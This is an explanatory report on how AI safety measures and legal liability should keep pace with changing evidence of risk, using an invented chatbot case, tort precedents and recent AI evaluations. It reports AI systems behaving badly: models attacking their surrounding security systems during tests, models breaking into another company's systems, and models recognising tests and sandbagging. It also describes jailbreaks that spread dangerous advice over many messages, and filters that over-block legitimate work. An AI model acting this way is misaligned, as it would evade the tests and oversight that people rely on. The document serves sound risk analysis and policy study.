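# Whether AI safety measures must track evolving scientific understanding of risk

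## What does it mean for safety measures to keep up with the science?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a safety measure is anything a developer does to make harm from a model less likely or less severe. Some measures change the model itself through training. Others are applied outside the model, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on who may use it, monitoring of its use, and containment that isolates it from other computer systems. Developers choose these measures based on the evidence they have at the time, but later research on the models sometimes shows that a choice was worse than it looked.

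When scientific understanding of a risk changes, a developer may have to change its safety measure, and a court may hold it liable if it doesn't. Both depend partly on whether the developer is judged by what was known when it adopted the measure, when the harm occurred, or when the court ruled. Courts have faced the same question over asbestos, medicines and farm machinery for half a century, and much of the vocabulary comes from those disputes. In AI, the question arises mostly for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time.

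### An invented case

In January 2027 a developer releases a chatbot that runs on a frontier model. The chatbot is hosted, meaning the model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can change it for every user on any day. A filter checks each message and reply separately and blocks dangerous medical advice, such as a toxic combination of medicines. Before the release, the developer ran an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or whether a safety measure stops it. Staff sent 5,000 single messages asking for dangerous advice, and the filter stopped 99% of them. Nearly every competitor uses the same filter design.

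In May, university researchers publish a paper on filters that read one message at a time. They test the filters with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safety measures should block. The filters miss dangerous advice when it comes out in pieces over a long conversation, because no single message looks alarming. The researchers also describe a prototype filter that reads the whole conversation. It catches most of the advice the other filters miss, but costs about twice as much to run.

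The developer changes nothing. Its safety framework, a published policy that says which capabilities trigger which safety measures, requires a medical filter that passes the evaluation. The filter still passes because the 5,000 test messages haven't changed since January. In September, a user who isn't trying to trick the chatbot asks about her medicines over forty messages, follows the advice and ends up in hospital. She sues, and in 2029 a court has to decide whether the filter was good enough. A wait that long would not be unusual. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), an article on American injury law, says that several years or even decades often pass between the filing of a claim and a final judgment.

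### Which date counts

Under a time-of-adoption standard, the court judges the filter by the knowledge available in January. The developer probably wins, because nobody had yet described the failure in long conversations. It had to investigate properly before the release, but the May paper did not add to its obligations. However, available knowledge can include much more than the developer's own staff had read. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp.* (1973), an asbestos case, an American appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert, who "must keep abreast of scientific knowledge, discoveries, and advances" (quoted on the Widener Law school blog). According to ELR's summary of the case, knowledge of the dangers had been public for more than 30 years. If an obscure 2025 paper had described the filter's weakness, the developer could lose even under this standard.

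Under a continuing standard, the developer has to justify a safety measure by the knowledge available at each point when it could still change the measure. The filter was defensible in January, but the developer would have to justify separately leaving it in place until September. The developer has to follow the research, work out whether a finding applies to its own product, and act within a reasonable time. The argument in court would then be about whether four months was long enough to confirm the result, build a new filter, test it and switch over.

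How much a continuing standard adds depends heavily on whether the developer still controls the model. If the developer had let people download the model, it could not have changed the copies on their machines, and for those copies a continuing standard would have had much the same effect as a time-of-adoption standard. The European Union's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), also takes control into account. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, which would include the January chatbot. If a manufacturer keeps control after release, for instance because it can still supply updates, courts are to consider the moment when that control ended. According to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a notice of the law's publication, the preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

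Under a hindsight standard, the court uses whatever it knows in 2029, even if nobody knew it earlier. In this case, that gives the same answer as a continuing standard because the paper came out before the injury. If the paper had come out in November, after the injury, a court would excuse the developer under a continuing standard but not under a hindsight standard. Reading the published research would not have protected the developer then. It could only have done more research of its own, bought insurance, or held the product back.

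At least one prominent court has judged liability in hindsight. Ausness's law review article on product design, *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* (2012), recounts the 1982 *Beshada* case, in which asbestos manufacturers argued that doctors did not recognise the danger of low concentrations until the 1960s. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to hear the argument. It held that liability depended on the condition of the product, not on what the manufacturer could have known, and expected this rule to push manufacturers to find risks sooner. Two years later, in *Feldman*, the same court returned to judging manufacturers by the knowledge available to them, at least for prescription drugs, and most American courts have since followed *Feldman*.

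*Feldman* also gives reason not to rely too heavily on the single date in May. In that case, an antibiotic discoloured a girl's teeth. A 1956 study found that drugs of this family built up in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1957 researchers saw yellow fluorescence, but no staining, in the teeth and bones of laboratory animals, and studies in 1959 and 1960 found the same in cystic fibrosis patients on massive doses. The link to permanent discoloration in people became clear only in 1963, when doctors began to complain to the manufacturer. The court left the jury to decide when the manufacturer should have made the connection. Evidence about a chatbot filter could build up piecemeal too, and the parties would then dispute when the knowledge became available as well as which standard to apply.

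### What kind of knowledge is new

The May paper contains three separate findings, and each calls for a different response.

One finding is that long conversations with the chatbot can yield dangerous advice. The developer can act on this even if nobody has a better filter. It could warn users, cut conversations short, or stop the chatbot from discussing doses at all.

Another is that a test was misleading. The 99% came from single messages, so the developer learned very little from it about conversations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies with the most advanced models, says a test has external validity when its results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. This evaluation lacked it. The Chapter's glossary also mentions a more troubling problem, in which a model detects the evaluation and deliberately under-performs.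 News of this kind is easy to ignore because the product has not changed. The filter may even be adequate, but the developer has lost its reason for believing so. The natural response is a new test, which may or may not lead to a new filter.

The remaining finding is that a better remedy is available, in this case the filter that reads whole conversations. On its own, this is the weakest ground for complaint, since almost every product is eventually surpassed. Under the European Union directive, a product is not defective just because a better one, or an update, is already on the market or arrives later. The complaint is stronger when the developer also knows that the old filter fails in a way the new one would prevent.

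A measure can be current in one of these respects and out of date in another. Suppose that in June the developer adds a warning about long medical conversations but keeps the old filter and still quotes the 99% figure to customers. The warning reflects the current understanding of the hazard, but the filter and the figure are out of date. A competitor might install the whole-conversation filter because a supplier offers it cheaply, then test it with the same 5,000 single messages. That company would have the newest remedy but no good evidence that it works. Calling either company's measures "up to date" would hide these gaps.

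### Three senses of "state of the art"

Lawyers and regulators often describe the required level of safety as the "state of the art", but the phrase has no settled meaning. Ausness found American courts using it for industry custom, the standards of independent bodies, government regulations, and the technical or scientific knowledge feasible at the time of manufacture. Written standards and regulations can vary widely in strictness, so it is more useful to separate three underlying senses: common practice, the best feasible technique, and the most advanced knowledge.

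In one sense, keeping up means following common practice, or what most companies in the field do. Manufacturers tend to favour this sense, as Widener Law observes, while injured people prefer one tied to the cutting edge. But a whole industry can be behind. In *Hillrichs v. Avco*, an Iowa case that Ausness describes, the rollers of a corn-picking machine caught a man's hand, and he could not shut the machine off quickly. No corn picker on the market had an emergency stop, though one would have cost less than fifty dollars and other machines with rollers, such as printing presses, already had one. The court held that following custom was not the same as meeting the state of the art, and upheld the judgment for the injured man.

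The best feasible technique is what a company could have built at an acceptable cost, whether or not anyone was building it. According to Justia's summary, a New Jersey ruling involving the toolmaker Skil uses this sense, requiring a manufacturer that calls a safer technology unfeasible to prove the state of the technology when the product left its control. People disagree about how finished a technique has to be. *Standardization and the state of the art*, from the German workplace safety body KAN, cites European machinery guidance under which a solution must be affordable and generally available on the market, so manufacturers need not adopt anything still in development. Ausness would let an injured person rely on a design that no company had adopted, if it was technologically and commercially feasible at the time of sale.

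"State of the art" can mean the most advanced scientific knowledge of a risk at the time. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court described state-of-the-art evidence in this sense as evidence that a risk was "neither known nor knowable" with the science available at the time of manufacture or distribution. Europe's development risks defence uses the same sense, freeing a manufacturer from liability if the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect. A developer can fall short of this standard even when no remedy exists, because it could still have known about the danger and disclosed it.

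Applied to the invented filter, the three senses give different answers, sometimes on the same day:

| Sense of "state of the art" | January 2027 | September 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Common practice | Passes: nearly all competitors use the same design | Still passes, if competitors have not moved |
| Best feasible technique | Arguable: reading whole conversations was possible, but nobody had shown a need to pay for it | Fails if a working prototype counts; passes if the technique must be on the market |
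| Most advanced knowledge | Passes: no accessible research described the failure | Fails: the May paper described it |

Legal systems also use "state of the art" for different levels. German law, as KAN explains, has used a three-step scale since a constitutional court decision on nuclear power in 1978. The lowest step is generally accepted good practice, which most practitioners have tried and accepted. The middle step is the "state of the art", which refers to advanced methods, preferably with a record of success in the field. The highest is the state of science and technology. The European code for AI places the state of the art beyond best practice, at the forefront of research. A developer that promises "state-of-the-art safety" without saying more could mean any of these. In an economic analysis, *Should 'State of the Art' Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, Boyd and Ingberman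 (1995) found that the effect of a state-of-the-art defence on product safety depends on whether courts test for customary practice or for technological advancement.

### Duties before harm and liability after it

A law can require a developer to keep its safety measures current, or it can make the developer pay when an outdated measure hurts someone. Under the first approach, a legislature or agency sets a rule, and officials check compliance and can penalize companies before anyone is injured. If such a rule had required the developer to respond to new research within a month, the developer would have broken it by the end of June. Under the second approach, the user has no claim until September. She then has to show that she suffered harm and that the developer's conduct or product caused it, which van der Merwe and colleagues expect to be difficult in many AI cases.

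Liability comes in two main forms. Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The date of knowledge matters here because nobody can take care against a danger they had no means of discovering. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that anyone was careless; the classic examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Under a pure version of strict liability, the date would be irrelevant. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe American law on defective products as a mixture of stricter and more negligence-like rules that varies from state to state. In the negligence-like parts, the date matters through the definition of a defect or through a state-of-the-art defence.

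Regulatory duties and liability also affect each other. American courts often treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, while following the rule is typically necessary but not enough to avoid liability. If the regulator's rule of January 2027 had required only a filter on single messages, the developer could have fully complied and still lost in court in 2029.

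## How fast does knowledge about AI risks and safeguards change?

In the invented case, one paper changed what the developer knew about the hazard, the test and the remedy on the same day. In real AI research since 2025, knowledge of the three has changed at different rates, and new findings have not always shown more danger. The clearest examples are cyberattacks for hazards, biology for tests, and jailbreaks for remedies.

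### Hazard: how long a hacking task a model can finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. AISI could not yet tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

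The length of a task here means the time a human expert would need for it, not the time the model takes. AISI tests models on self-contained exercises that require finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system. It timed experts on more than a third of the exercises and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses a model's success rate on short and long exercises to calculate the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to get the doubling time.

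The revision makes a large difference to planning. Starting from 16 minutes, the November estimate of an eight-month doubling time leads to tasks of about 45 minutes after a year, while the February estimate of 4.7 months leads to about 94 minutes. A developer that planned its safety measures around the November estimate would have prepared for tasks about half as long as the February estimate implied, and the newest models had already exceeded even the February estimate.

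Part of the revision probably comes from the method. The eight-month figure, which AISI called a rough upper bound, comes from a chart in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that goes back to early 2023. The later estimate starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. If progress sped up around then, a later starting point would give a shorter doubling time even without any new models. The 4.7-month estimate does not depend on one unusual model, though, since leaving out any single model still gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, a research non-profit.

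The exercises are also becoming too easy to measure the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its cap on how much text the model could process. AISI keeps the cap to compare models over time, and accepts that this understates their abilities. Without the cap, the success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length.

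AISI's other tests use small simulated company networks. In three of ten attempts, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a network that no model had completed before. An earlier version of the same model had not managed this, so even a developer that reviewed the evidence at every new release could have missed the change. But these networks had no active defences, and AISI does not know how well the results apply to real systems that are defended. Its knowledge of what models can do has changed much faster than its knowledge of how much damage they would cause.

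On 16 October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best model that anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a developer that limits access to its own model gains roughly half a year before people can run a comparable one without those limits. Two weeks later, Epoch AI reported that researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. They did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The result changes what is known about a safety practice as well as about a model, because publishing a fix before users receive it can now help attackers at low cost.

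### Testing: a laboratory trial with novices

Many researchers worry that AI models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Most public evidence had come from written questions and planning exercises. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested the idea in a physical laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

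For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% would do so with AI and 12% without it.

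Nine successes are too few to compare the groups confidently. Because people succeeded so rarely, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two that are easier to separate from the core sequence. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a moderate hindrance to more than twice the success rate. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is also weaker evidence than the main outcome.

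Some of the other results favoured the AI group. Its members did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Counting only finished viruses would not have shown this partial progress.

The trial is reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn a typical novice into a competent laboratory worker within eight weeks, but it is much weaker evidence about later models. The models changed even during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Participants were also not especially good at getting help from the models. Two in five members of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model. Someone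 with more practice, or with software built for laboratory work, might gain more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Hong and colleagues' result is at least as informative about the earlier tests as about AI's effect at the laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%. AISI found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan, compared with people using only the internet. Anyone relying on those results would have expected a much larger effect at the bench than Hong and colleagues found.

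The laboratory evidence is also mixed. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between model use and success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. AISI gives no figures, so its claim is hard to weigh against a published trial.

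### Testing: models that recognise a test

Most evaluations test a model directly rather than the people using it, and they can also mislead. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that, in one of the main developments since January 2025, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Some models can also change their behaviour when they recognise a test, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). If that happens, a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release.

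AISI has studied sandbagging, which is deliberate under-performance on tests. Models can sandbag when researchers instruct them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitoring. In its report on models released up to October 2025, AISI had no evidence of a model doing so unprompted. It tried to detect instructed sandbagging by analysing models' written output and their internal activity. Both methods were less accurate with a larger model and a more complex task, and AISI expects detection to get harder if models write out less of their reasoning.

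Evidence that models may behave differently when they recognise a test can affect more safety measures than a new result about cyberattacks. AISI's cyber figures concern particular models, whereas this evidence casts doubt on any earlier evaluation that a model might have recognised, including ones that a developer passed long ago and still cites.

### Remedy: how much work it takes to break a safety measure

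To test protections against misuse, AISI has experts act as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many harmful requests. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. The experts found a universal jailbreak for the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. For the later system, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. These times measure expert effort, not how long a safeguard lasts after release. Two systems are also too few to show a trend, and biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects.

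Elsewhere AISI saw much less progress. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent systems. Protection was usually weaker for harmful requests outside biology, and models that people can download remained easy to attack because users can remove or disable the protections. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into building and testing their defences.

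A developer with weak protection against jailbreaks may be behind its competitors rather than behind the latest research. In August 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that two of four leading models withstood all of a large set of common jailbreaks, while the other two failed against many of them. The two that passed may still be vulnerable to an expert who invents a new one. As of its report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

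### Six months from data to publication

Hong and colleagues finished their trial on 22 August 2025 and published it on 18 February 2026, about 26 weeks later. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from more than 50 tests. Epoch calculates that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023, and that the median lead since then has been about seven weeks. At that rate, the leading model would change three or four times in 26 weeks.

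Epoch AI's scores show that the lead in fact changed on four dates:

| Date | Highest-scoring model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 (during the trial) | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |

The same delay would have mattered less in the past. If the trial had ended on 22 August 2023 and taken as long to publish, it would have appeared while GPT-4 was still the leading model.

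The calculation shows that the models in the trial were already several steps behind the best available when readers first saw the results. A new leader does not necessarily make an old result wrong, however. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, and some increases are smaller than the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by only half a point. The index also measures general ability, so a higher score does not show that a model would help a novice more in the laboratory.

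Evidence that can be gathered quickly tends to be less direct. AISI can run its hacking exercises on each new model, but nobody can repeat an eight-week trial with 153 people every seven weeks. The studies that come closest to measuring real harm are therefore likely to be the most out of date, and a developer that waits for them will usually be deciding about a newer model than the one studied.

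Some people may also know a result before it is published. AISI reached its 4.7-month estimate internally in February 2026 and reported it in May. In the biology trial, an advisory board authorised publication. One of its members represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the work, so someone close to the developers presumably knew the result before the public did.

### What experts disagree about, and what has stayed the same

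Experts disagree about how to interpret new results, which makes the results harder to act on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), which reviews work on managing risks from frontier models, from planning to mitigation, describes "a notable lack of stable scientific consensus" and attributes it to the pace of technological change. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) recorded that some experts thought risks such as losing control of AI were decades away, while others thought severe dangers to the public could come within a few years. They also interpreted the existing evidence differently, so more data alone may not resolve the disagreement.

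Readers can disagree about the biology trial in the same way. Some may conclude from the 5.2% and 6.6% figures that the danger was exaggerated, while others may conclude from the upper end of the interval, the partial progress and the newer models that it is close. The data don't rule out either conclusion. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

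There is a good case that all this overstates how much has changed. The January 2025 report already said that every technical method for reducing AI risks had limitations. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said that sophisticated attackers could get around existing protections, and that the protections worked better in some settings than in others. The August 2026 leaderboard still describes the much-improved protections as imperfect. The best filters became much harder to break over those nineteen months, but filters could still fail, and a developer that installed one in 2026 had good reason to know this.

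Ziosi and colleagues' own classification partly supports this view. They distinguish three kinds of problem: questions on which science has reached no consensus, practices that conflict with established risk management, and measures that people apparently agree on but carry out poorly. Developers do not need new research to fix the third kind. AISI's finding that robustness depends mostly on effort also supports this view.

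However, a developer can know that filters fail without knowing which ones fail, how often, or what to replace them with. In the invented case, the developer had good reason in January to expect that its medical filter would miss something, and so to keep testing it. But only the May paper showed where the filter failed and what would work better.

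## How do developers choose safety measures when the evidence is incomplete?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down how they choose safety measures for a model they don't yet fully understand, and their steps are much the same. The developer names a threat, sets a threshold for the capability that would make the threat serious, tests the model, leaves a margin for error, chooses measures, and records why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

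Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI has since added procedures, which it described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) in November 2026.

### From a threat to a release

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI currently tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Less well-understood dangers go on a separate research list, so a serious threat could go untracked because nobody knows how to measure it.

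The developer then decides how capable a model must be before the threat requires stronger measures. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

Developers usually test models with both automated exercises, which they can repeat on each new model, and expert assessments. Because either can miss something, developers also leave a margin for error, as the EU's code for AI requires. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some measures before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI took a similar approach to cyberattacks in late 2025, when it began planning as though each new model could reach its "High" risk level. Its models' score on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New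 OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

The choice of measures depends on how the harm could happen. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes between an attacker who misuses the model and a model that takes unauthorised actions on its own. Limiting access to the model helps against the attacker, but a model can also cause harm during training or testing, before any customer has access. OpenAI therefore needs containment and monitoring inside the company as well.

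Finally, the developer has to justify releasing the model. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case before broad release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports covering its models as a group and a system card for each new model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review release decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

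### When tests cannot exclude a danger

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer that cannot exclude the danger takes the same measures as if the danger were present.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary protections, the AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) Standard, if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stricter safeguards. If the model had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before releasing it. A lack of proof that a model was dangerous was therefore not enough to justify releasing it under the ASL-2 Standard.

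Developers with the same evidence can make different decisions depending on how much risk they accept. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a danger threshold. Its test catches 70% of models that have crossed and never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 80 would be below the threshold and pass, and 6 would be above it and pass anyway. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that the model has crossed from 20% to about 7% (6 out of 86). A developer that rules out a danger only below 5% would still have to add safeguards, while one that acts only when the danger is more likely than not would add none, with or without the test.

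The phrase "sufficiently far away" doesn't supply the 5%. The developer has to decide how small the remaining chance must be.

### Two precautions over biology in 2025

Anthropic used this rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, the tests included trials of whether the model helped people acquire biological weapons, expert assessments, virology questions, and attempts to evade companies' screening of DNA orders. The results did not show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule it out, so it applied ASL-3. The safeguards combined stronger security against theft of the model with filters to block help with weapons of mass destruction.

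OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In June 2025 it had warned that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology and described plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. In July it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rated it High as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

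Later evidence, including the trial by Hong and colleagues that summer, has not settled whether either decision was necessary. By 2026, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold for known weapons, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on its evaluations. Even if the models of 2025 did not yet need that year's safeguards, Anthropic had them running before a more capable model arrived.

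Starting early also gave Anthropic time to find weaknesses in its filters. It had been paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that by October 2026 it had met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks of its biological filters at least as well as those outsiders do collectively, based on Anthropic's own comparison.

### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

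With GPT-6 Astra, better evidence arrived within weeks. On 7 August 2026, while still developing the model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
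- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

When OpenAI made its announcement, which gave no scores, its results were a few days old and it had reached its conclusion the night before. Even so, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use in which Astra could take actions, including during training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reported that a significant number of the paused activities were still on hold and that monitoring required roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Some of these measures were also a response to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's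 systems during a test.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra's training data may have included material from the test, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also built one attack that broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

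This is much stronger evidence than either developer had in the biology cases of 2025. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the evidence covers only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have unpublished results, and its designation suggests that it was willing to infer the wider ability from a few difficult examples.

Before release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the model still did not refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring and limits on access. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber capabilities.

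OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the surrounding security systems when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it would be weaker evidence if Astra had recognised the tests, as some models can.

The further tests supported OpenAI's initial caution. If OpenAI had waited for the results before tightening its controls, it would have spent another 25 days developing a Critical model under the old controls. In November, OpenAI said it was also holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

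### A threshold judged not crossed

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about novel weapons in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026. It treated the model as having crossed the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* says a model crosses CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team design and use a novel chemical or biological weapon without the extremely specialised expertise otherwise needed.

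Anthropic reasoned largely by comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in it. Anthropic thought these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce experts, but it still gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

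The comparison is only as reliable as Anthropic's conclusion, in the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic reached that conclusion with some uncertainty. In June it had called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Comparing each new model with the last can also miss several modest improvements that add up to a large one. Anthropic would answer that it looked for specific weaknesses and still found them in Opus 5.5.

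Outsiders have checked only part of this reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. In the system card's summary, Anthropic cites external testing to support its conclusion about AI research but not its conclusion about CB-2.

MCNAIR did examine the CB-2 conclusion, but for Mythos 5.1 and using only the public evidence. It pointed out that the conclusion depended heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. Anthropic has a good reason to use these evaluations, because an automated quiz cannot easily show whether a model can replace a rare specialist. But they are slow to repeat for each new model. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of, an RNA sequence design task, had first appeared in May.

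### What precaution costs users

Filters also block people with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 hands most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose a wider margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms. OpenAI likewise expected more friction at Astra's launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that its monitoring might interrupt long tasks or work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity.

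Precautions can block a lot of legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic changed its filters in August 2026 so that they blocked biology requests to Fable 5 about 85% less often. Anthropic wanted to reduce false alarms, which had kept biologists from getting answers to harmless questions, but it still blocked work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could also help an attacker. A cut that large suggests that Anthropic had come to see most of the earlier blocks as unnecessary.

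Both developers respond by adjusting the filters and giving wider access to people they have verified. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity professionals and biological research organisations, and OpenAI plans to expand access for people who defend computer systems. These programmes help known organisations most. An independent researcher or a small laboratory may have the same need but find it harder to prove.

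The best argument for starting with strict measures is that developers can loosen a filter within days but cannot undo an attack. The argument holds only if they do loosen the measures later.

### Developers judging their own models

The company that sets a threshold also builds the model, runs most of the tests and loses money if it delays a release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest update, describes the update as an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough to justify misuse safeguards.

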